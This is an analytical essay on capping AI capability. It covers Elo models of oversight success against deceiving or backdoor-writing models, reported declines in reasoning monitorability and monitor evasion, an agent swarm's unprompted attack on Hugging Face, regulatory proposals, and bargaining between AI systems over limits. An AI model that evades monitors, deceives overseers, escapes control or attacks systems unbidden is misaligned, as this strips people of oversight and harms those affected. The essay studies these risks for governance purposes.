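The formula needs each side's rating in the particular game, but the gap in the table is in general ability. To get the table's percentages, Engels and colleagues took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and estimated how each game rating changed with it. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because those backdoors were harder to spot. The percentages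 are also for oversight that can run in several stages, with the best number of stages for each game.

On these estimates, oversight at a gap of 400 would be close to useless in all four games. Debate has a higher success rate than the others, but it is about what a judge would get by tossing a coin.

I wouldn't

 treat the numbers as forecasts, because the 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377. That is a range of only 274 points, so every figure for a gap of 400 extends a trend beyond the data. The strongest model was a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025. The researchers also told the models to deceive and didn't train them to, and playing at escape is very different from escaping. In Wargames a third model decided what happened, and it had habits of its own. A scientist called Dr Anya Sharma turned up in 12% of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

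Some omissions make the results too pessimistic. The overseers in Mafia, Debate and Backdoor Code can do little except read, talk and vote, whereas real overseers could cut off a system's network access, examine its parameters or spend a month studying one program. Other omissions make the results too optimistic, since real backdoors can be spread across many files and two advanced debaters might cooperate to fool the judge.

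### From a failure rate to a level

The model is still useful for seeing how a tolerated failure rate could turn into a level for the cap. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in general ability, and let $A$ be the overseer's rating advantage on a task when both sides have the same general ability. In the simplest case, each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating on the task. If people will tolerate a probability of failure $f$, the formula above requires

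$$\Delta \le A - 400\log_{10}\frac{1-f}{f}$$

For a 1% failure rate the last term is about 800, and for one in 10,000 it is about 1,600. On an even task, where $A = 0$, the overseer would therefore have to be more capable than the system. A system can safely be ahead of its overseers only on tasks that are easier to oversee than to subvert. When $A$ is 1,000 and the failure rate is 1%, the widest safe gap is about 200 points.

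The same system could therefore be overseen safely in one job but not in another. $A$ may be enormous if the system writes mathematical proofs that a simple program can check line by line. But $A$ could well be negative if the system recommends a fifty-year economic plan, because the people judging the plan won't see most of its effects until much later.

Overseers could also work in stages. People would check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, and once they trusted it they would use it to check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. With $n$ equal stages, all of which have to succeed independently, the probability of success is

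$$P(n) = \left(1+10^{(\Delta/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

With a gap of 800 and a task that gives the overseer an advantage of 800, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one stage and 88% with five. Beyond five stages, the success rate falls because each extra stage is another chance to fail. On an even task, adding stages doesn't help. At a gap of 400, for example, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one stage and 6% with two.

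A success rate of 88% may still be too low. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating a "half-life" of control for cases where people repeat the process and a single failure is permanent. With an 88% success rate, people who went through the five stages once a year would be more likely than not to have lost control by the end of the sixth year.

### Reading the reasoning of more capable models

Overseers get some of their advantage from reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, where a plan may appear before the model acts on it. This is one source of monitorability, or how well people or trusted tools can tell what a system is doing and why. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

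OpenAI's model card for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in 2026, at most output lengths.

In its safety overview, OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That conclusion rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

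The more capable model was harder to monitor and, on OpenAI's tests, better behaved. But people rely partly on monitoring to know how a model behaves, so good test results become less reassuring as models get harder to monitor.

This doesn't prove that monitorability has to fall as capability rises. OpenAI compared only a few models, and changes in how it trained them may explain the drop. Still, the trend could plausibly continue, because a plan is easiest to hide when the model doesn't need to write it down, and a more capable model can probably do more without writing. For example, a model might need only one line of notes for a problem that took its predecessor several pages.

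A regulator could let capability rise only while monitors catch an agreed share of planted misbehaviour. This would avoid converting Elo points into a measure of danger. But the planted cases would have to be as subtle as anything the model might do on its own, which gets harder to ensure as the gap between the model and its overseers widens.

### Checks that fail together

People use more than monitors to hold powerful institutions in check. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could keep a superintelligence within a limited role in government, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Rost argues that theories of government assume, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The AI in this example has authority over people, but people would need much the same checks on a superintelligence that governed nobody.

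Rost's comparison with central banks shows what changes:

| Check | On a central bank | On a far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The bank publishes its minutes | People may be unable to follow the reasoning even if they can read all of it |
| Answerability | Officials testify to legislators, who have economists on their staff | Legislators may be unable to tell a good justification from a bad one |
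| Sanctions | Politicians can replace the bank's leaders | People can impose them only if the AI can't get around them |
| Correction | Legislators can change the bank's mandate | This works only if the AI accepts correction or can't resist it |

The checks on a central bank can fail separately. A secretive bank still has to testify, and politicians can still replace its governor. Rost argues that with a radically more capable AI, the checks that make up accountability would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to judge the AI's performance for themselves. Three independent checks that each miss a problem 10% of the time will all miss it 0.1% of the time, but 10% of the time if they always fail for the same reason. Safety might therefore worsen suddenly when the capability gap between an AI and its overseers reaches a certain size, with little warning at smaller gaps.

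A cap could help most by keeping a system correctable. Rost describes three main ways a superintelligence might remain so. It might value being corrected, its design might make resistance impossible however clever it is, or it might lack the ability to resist. Rost dismisses the third because it contradicts the assumption that the system is radically more capable than people, but a cap is meant to make that assumption false. A system could be far better at chemistry than any chemist and still be unable to stop someone from switching it off. Rost does not estimate how far a system's abilities can exceed people's before it could prevent them from doing so.

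People also don't have to understand a system to judge it. A patient who knows no surgery can still look up how many of a surgeon's patients survived. Rost accepts that a track record can support an AI's authority when the gap is moderate. If the gap is much larger, the AI might influence the measures people use to judge it, or change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes, which are also the areas where overseers are likely to have the largest advantage in the Elo model.

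Even there, if an AI does its first job very well, legislatures have good reason to give it a second and a third. Each decision could be sensible and democratic, and people could still end up handing over most of their government. A cap on capability wouldn't prevent this, because the AI's power would grow while its capability stayed the same.

### What a low cap would cost

The simplest way to keep the gap safe is to set the cap barely above human level. The cost is whatever a more capable system would have done for people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to weigh such benefits against the risk of extinction, counting only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching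 it now would kill everyone with probability $x$, the launch raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%.

That figure is less useful than it looks, because it compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also models waiting while researchers make the system safer. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate before the launch, $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful one, and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In his basic model, if the risk starts high enough to justify waiting, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

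$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, $r$ is about 0.22 and $p^*$ is about 10%. People should then wait about three years if the risk starts at 20%, and about seven if it starts at 50%.

Many people would consider a 10% chance of extinction far too high. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would probably favour much more caution. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other factors matter too. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, called the accelerationist position he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

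A cap is also different from a delay, because people could use the capped system in the meantime. Let $B_c$ and $B_u$ be the benefits of a capped and an uncapped system if all goes well, and $x_c$ and $x_u$ their risks of catastrophe. In a once-and-for-all choice on Bostrom's terms, ignoring any value if things go badly, the capped system is better when

$$\frac{B_c}{B_u} > \frac{1-x_u}{1-x_c}$$

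If the capped system's risk is 1% and the uncapped system's is 10%, the capped system has to provide more than 91% of the uncapped system's benefits to be the better choice. If the uncapped system's risk is 50%, about 51% is enough. How much benefit a cap gives up depends a lot on how much of it requires capability above the cap. In medicine that share might be smaller than it seems, since clinical trials take time.

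People could also raise the cap later and lose only the extra benefits they would have had in the meantime, but that loss can still be large. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, about 62 million a year, so a cap that delayed effective treatments by even a few years could lead to very many deaths.

In Bostrom's models, the best policy is often to move quickly to a system capable of superintelligence and then pause before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. This is a reason not to set a cap far below the safe limit, because researchers would learn less about dangerous systems by studying much weaker ones.

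### Rivals and the lower edge

A capped system also has to withstand systems built by developers who ignore the cap. Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development could push the work underground or into less cooperative states, and that a national-security exemption could move it into the military. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that capability jumps when it ends. A cap could fail in the same ways, leaving compliant developers to defend against more capable systems.

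The Elo formula applies to defence as well as oversight. In an even contest, a defender rated 400 points below an attacker wins about 9% of the time. Defenders can usually avoid an even contest, though, because they may have more computers, control of their own networks and time to fix weaknesses before an attack.

In an invented example, the overseers have 1,000 points of general ability. They have a 1,000-point advantage on the tasks they oversee and tolerate a 1% failure rate, so the cap can be no higher than 1,200. A system below 1,100 isn't worth building. Defenders have a 400-point advantage over attackers and want at least even odds, so the cap can be no more than 400 points below the strongest rival.

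| Strongest uncapped rival | Lowest acceptable cap | Highest safe cap | Room between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 1,550 | 1,150 | 1,200 | 50 |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 1,200 | None |

In the last row, any system able to withstand the rival is too capable to oversee. People could make room for a workable cap again by holding the rival back or by strengthening defences that don't depend on advanced AI, such as secure software and stocks of vaccines. They could also improve their tools for oversight, as long as they can check that the tools work without trusting the capped system.

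A safe and useful range seems likely to exist for work whose results people can check easily, at least while uncapped rivals aren't far ahead. The case is much weaker for systems that run a company or plan a war on their own judgement, because people would struggle to assess those decisions even afterwards. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said that AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He also expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, tests on weaker models may not reveal where the safe range ends, and a regulator would have to raise the cap in small steps and check at each one that oversight still works.

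## Holding developers and states to a limit

Raising a cap in small steps works only if somebody can refuse the next step and make developers obey. Two proposals from 30 November 2026 differ on who that should be. Amodei asked for binding laws. A few hours later, as Diario TI reports, Altman and Brockman proposed standards that AI companies would agree on among themselves, with no specific role for government.

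### OpenAI's rising cap

Under OpenAI's proposal, the limits could rise as people become more capable and as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to prove that they can monitor their models, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI did not describe a test for this. If the test planted misbehaviour and required monitors to catch 95% of it, a developer whose monitors caught only 80% would have to stay at the threshold while it improved them. A rule like this could easily stop OpenAI first, because monitorability dropped with Astra.

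OpenAI argues for shared standards because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a disadvantage. It says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". It published its log-perplexity scores, despite their commercial sensitivity, to help developers establish a common measure of progress. Amodei welcomed that, according to Diario TI.

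But the proposal doesn't set a level for the limit, specify a penalty for breaking it, or say who would enforce it. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. If a company judged its own monitors good enough, competitors who disagreed would have no way to overrule it. OpenAI also named no institution through which society could decide how high the limit should be.

Companies might not be able to make such an agreement alone, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. Amodei has suggested limited antitrust exemptions for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* So even a cap that companies run themselves may need a government's permission.

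### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

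He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

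*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five principles. According to Diario TI, the law would cover only frontier companies, those that build the most advanced models.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents |
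| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get roughly the access of an employee |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next one, or longer if an agency decides so |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching improvements in safety |

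The last row comes closest to a cap, and Amodei prefers it to a limit on compute. He gave no values for the thresholds, so his proposal, like OpenAI's, sets no level. It has an enforcer and a sanction, because regulators could stop a training run. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply, and states to be free to pass stricter laws.

In *Part 2*, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) agrees that pacing sounds better than a pause, but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. He argues that until somebody specifies a mechanism, opponents will accuse supporters of wanting things they don't, and supporters will promise benefits that never arrive.

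### What a waiting period would slow

The waiting period is Amodei's most specific idea. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

The comparison makes sense if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Suppose the first generation takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations then take about 12 months, and the last five take only about 11 days in total. With a two-month wait between generations, the same ten take about 30 months. The wait would limit developers to no more than six generations a year, however fast the systems become.

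This example exaggerates the delay because it assumes that work stops during each wait. In practice, work would continue with older models and human researchers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a model of AI development built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improved model from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions.

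Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks.

Anthropic also moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days,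 though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can presumably start with better methods.

A legal waiting period would also need a careful definition of "significantly greater capabilities". If a developer improved its models by 5% at a time, each step might be too small to count as significant, but ten steps would compound to a 63% improvement. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the strongest one that has already completed its wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to define because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

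Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said the proposed waiting periods were "too fast" and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei answers that an agency could lengthen the periods substantially. That seems a reasonable start, provided the agency can act quickly, because a rule that takes a year to amend will not help if AI systems improve much faster than expected.

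### Stopping before a threshold

Capability thresholds have a different timing problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a scheme in which a developer must halt unless it convinces outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape control. He compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may take longer to stop than expected.

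If capability on some scale doubles every four months, and two months pass between a failed test and a halt, capability overshoots the threshold by about 41%. The regulator could lower the threshold to leave room for this, but it would have to guess the doubling time and the delay in advance.

Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies might carry on dangerously with official approval. Blocking a model also wouldn't contain the research behind it, which someone could steal and use elsewhere.

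Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports mandatory risk reports and testing but doubts they will be effective. He doesn't know how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in addition to the policy it follows itself.

These objections are serious, but they don't show that a regulator would be better off without the power to block a model. Lifland also expects decisions to be contested, but still thinks a government should have this power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. He would also limit the compute that companies use for AI research, which doesn't require judging whether a particular model is safe.

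### When breaking the limit pays

Whether the limit is on compute, capability or speed, a developer will be tempted to break it if its rivals comply. Suppose keeping the limit is worth 3 to a developer, breaking it alone is worth 4, and the penalty for getting caught is 5. If inspectors detect a breach with probability $d$, breaking the limit is worth $4-5d$ on average. It stops paying when

$$4 - 5d < 3, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d > 0.2$$

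So inspectors don't have to catch every breach. Any chance of detection above 20% is enough, at least if the developer cares only about the average result.

The rival's behaviour matters too. Before any penalty, the developer's payoffs might look like this:

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Developer breaks the limit | 4 | 1 |

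Without penalties, each company does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Breaking the limit gains a company exactly 1 whether or not the other complies, so with a penalty of 5, complying is the better choice if the detection rate is above 20%.

But the only company to comply might lose its customers and its best researchers. If that outcome is worth −2 instead of 0, a company gains 3 by breaking the limit when its rival does too, and the detection rate has to exceed 60% to deter it. If the company is confident its rival will comply, the rate only has to exceed 20%. Inspections therefore help both by deterring each company and by reassuring it that the others will comply.

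Weak inspections can be enough if a breach takes a long time. Inspectors with only a 5% chance of noticing an illegal training run each month have about a 26% chance of noticing it within six months. A small penalty is much harder to make up for. If the penalty is half the gain from breaking the limit, breaking it is still worthwhile even when detection is certain. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to \$1 million per violation, which is a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

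The biggest problem is how much there is to gain from breaking the limit. If breaking it is worth 10, the penalty has to be more than 7 even when inspectors catch every breach. A superintelligence could be worth far more than that to whoever builds it first, and it might help them avoid the penalty. Stopping an illegal training run is therefore much more useful than fining the developer afterwards, which is a good reason to prefer Amodei's blocking power to fines alone.

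### Pledges and pauses

Companies' record fits the table fairly well. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to hold models back until its protections were strong enough. It also promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3. In May 2025 it applied level-3 protections to a new model without having fully defined level 4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for level 4, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it originally promised.

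A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI had added a similar exception to its safety framework in 2025. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

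Both exceptions make sense for a company that fears being the only one to comply. But they also make its promise weakest when a rival is reckless, which is when the public most needs somebody to be careful.

Even so, companies sometimes pause without a law requiring it. In the summer of 2026, before its September pause, OpenAI interrupted its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

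These pauses were costly but short, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them. Rodriguez says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Rivals don't necessarily slow down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

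Outsiders also have trouble checking that a pause happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining. In its October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so some delay probably did occur, but the company alone decides when to resume and which work counts as safety research.

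Embedded evaluators could check both. METR began working inside Anthropic in the autumn, and in November it published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Diario TI reports that Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the published version for commercial reasons. Having evaluators who see the evidence is still much better than having none, but the public has to take their conclusion partly on trust.

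### Who should write the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, which could benefit whichever company is ahead.

Anthropic's lobbying is a better test of its intentions than the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October, Politico obtained a draft of a bill Anthropic was proposing. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than \$1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws, but Amodei argued in his November essay that states should be free to go further.

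Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the essay very good, but said this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. To settle the matter, Bullock proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

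Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has the opposite worry. He argues that Amodei wrote a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that established companies with many lawyers would shape the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and allow appeals would help further but would also slow it down, so a sensible law might let it halt a training run at once and hear the appeal afterwards.

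Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would skip gradual limits and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Because the bill sets the limit at human level, it would rule out the capped superintelligence that OpenAI has in mind. It would still have to define "surpasses", which is difficult for systems with uneven abilities.

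### Rivals abroad and open models

A law in one country also has to survive competition from other countries. Amodei estimates that US companies lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months at most. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, the United States can delay its own progress only by the length of that lead before China catches up. For example, if the United States is nine months ahead and slows to half speed, China catches up after 18 months, when US progress has been delayed by nine months.

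The lead would last longer if followers rely on the leader. Chinese developers can learn from American models' outputs and published methods, so a slower American frontier may give them less to copy. If their progress dropped to 70% of its earlier rate, the same lead would last 45 months and the slowdown would gain more than 22 months. Nobody knows how much their progress would slow, but Mowshowitz also doubts that China would advance the frontier far by itself.

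Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index of AI models in September 2026 with 58 points. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that its best open model scored 46.3. A government can regulate a company that runs its own model, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A cap therefore has to take effect before an open model is released.

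Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious. If China refused a deal and was set on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei gives international coordination a smaller role. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that domestic rules may have to come first, although the group's long-term plan starts with an international effort.

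### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has drafted one such deal, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Developers could train models with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP only under monitoring, but could do smaller runs freely. The ceiling is about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, so the agreement is much closer to a halt than to a cap above human level. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considers safe.

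To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move the chips to monitored sites. Inspectors could also visit suspected undeclared sites. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s could reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ceiling of $10^{24}$. One hidden cluster just under the registration limit would therefore be a minor problem, but a hundred working together could reach the ceiling in about 18 days.

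The agreement would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Without such a ban, better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed compute limit. The ban is the most intrusive part of the draft, since governments would have to judge what researchers may study. It would also be hard to enforce, because developing a new idea doesn't require a factory or power station that inspectors could find. It might still work reasonably well because testing an idea at scale takes chips, and the chips would be under inspection.

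The draft sets no end date. MIRI intends the restrictions to last until developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to help the coalition confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Otherwise, a country could keep its chips in working order while the agreement applied to it and start a large training run on the day it left.

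Amodei's objection to an American pause applies less to this agreement, because China would stop too. His other objection, that people would lose great benefits, still applies. It is also unclear who would decide that superintelligence had become safe, and the governments leading the coalition could find reasons to keep control. MIRI accepts that the political will for such a deal does not yet exist.

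### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain one another without a formal agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centres. It would have a strong reason to act, because it would be in danger whether the project succeeded or the developers lost control of the AI.

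Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the project succeeded, thinks it has a 50% chance of succeeding, and expects sabotage to stop it 60% of the time. Sabotage then prevents an average loss of

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 100 = 30$$

If retaliation and other losses come to 20, sabotage is worthwhile, and the state developing the model has a reason not to begin. If that state keeps copies of the model at several secret sites and sabotage works only 30% of the time, the expected benefit of sabotage falls to 15 and the threat is no longer credible.

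The rival also has to know when to act. Nobody has agreed how much capability would justify an attack, and a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one from outside. Suppose one large run in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and spies flag 80% of those bids but also 10% of the ordinary runs. Only about 30% of the flagged runs would then be real bids. A state that attacked every flagged run would mostly be attacking ordinary commercial projects, and might start a war with a nuclear power by mistake.

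Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reduce this danger by making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres away from cities and giving rivals more information about what happens inside them. These measures would help, but a state willing to let rivals see into its data centres could probably go further and accept inspections, which would let both sides agree on a level without guessing what the other would tolerate. Sabotage seems more useful as a threat to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. MIRI's draft also allows members to disable AI hardware that seriously threatens the coalition.

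### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments had agreed to much less by the start of December. In September, US President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes the accord's provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor could uncover problems that a company would prefer to hide, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored the auditor would face no legal penalty.

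Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's first call to slow down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. If each government sees a limit as a way for the other to win, a call from an American company is unlikely to persuade either.

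They have nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement set no limit on capability, compute or speed, and included no inspections.

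The incident channel could still make a later limit easier to enforce. Both governments would have to decide what counts as a serious incident, how soon to report it and how much to reveal about their own companies. Inspectors would need answers to the same questions, which are much easier to settle before either side suspects the other of cheating.

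## AI systems restraining one another

Powerful AI systems might one day agree among themselves to stay under a limit. As with an agreement between governments, this would work only if each could tell when another was cheating and do something about it. The systems would also need fairly stable goals and real control over resources, which current models may not have. If such systems existed, each might prefer a limit on all of them to a fight with the others.

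### Why a growing system might accept a limit

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, since war is costly and both sides could save the cost by settling beforehand. The same reasoning applies to two AI systems that compete for resources worth 100 in total. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each then expects a fight to bring it

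$$0.5 \times 100 - 10 = 40$$

so both do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40. One could get anything between 40 and 60, and the other would get the rest. Fearon's own example has a cost of 20 each, which widens the range to between 30 and 70. The more destructive a fight would be, the more room there is for a deal.

Two AI systems will find it harder to reach a deal when one is improving faster than the other. Suppose systems A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A, which is improving faster, expects an 80% chance of winning a fight next year. A would then expect 70 from fighting and accept nothing less in a deal, so B could get at most 30. B expects 40 from fighting now, so it has a reason to attack at once, even though the fight would destroy 20 that they could have shared.

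A could promise to take 55 next year and leave B with 45. Both would prefer that to fighting today. But once A is stronger, it has no reason to keep the promise, and B knows this. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In his account, the declining side attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later, and it may do so even if it never expects the other side to attack.

Paying B in advance may not be enough. In a version of Fearon's model with many years, the two sides divide an income each year, and each gives next year's income a weight of $\delta$ relative to this year's. A's chance of winning is $p_1$ this year and $p_2$ from next year on, and $c$ is what a fight costs B, measured in years of the whole income. Even if A lets B have everything this year, B does better to attack when

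$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, all the years together are worth ten times this year's income, so a cost of 10 out of 100 corresponds to $c = 1$. The left side is then 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. On the original scale of 100, B expects 40 from fighting and 19 from peace.

A believable limit on A's growth would solve the problem. Let $p$ be A's chance of winning next year. The highest $p$ that gives B no reason to attack now depends on how hard A will bargain.

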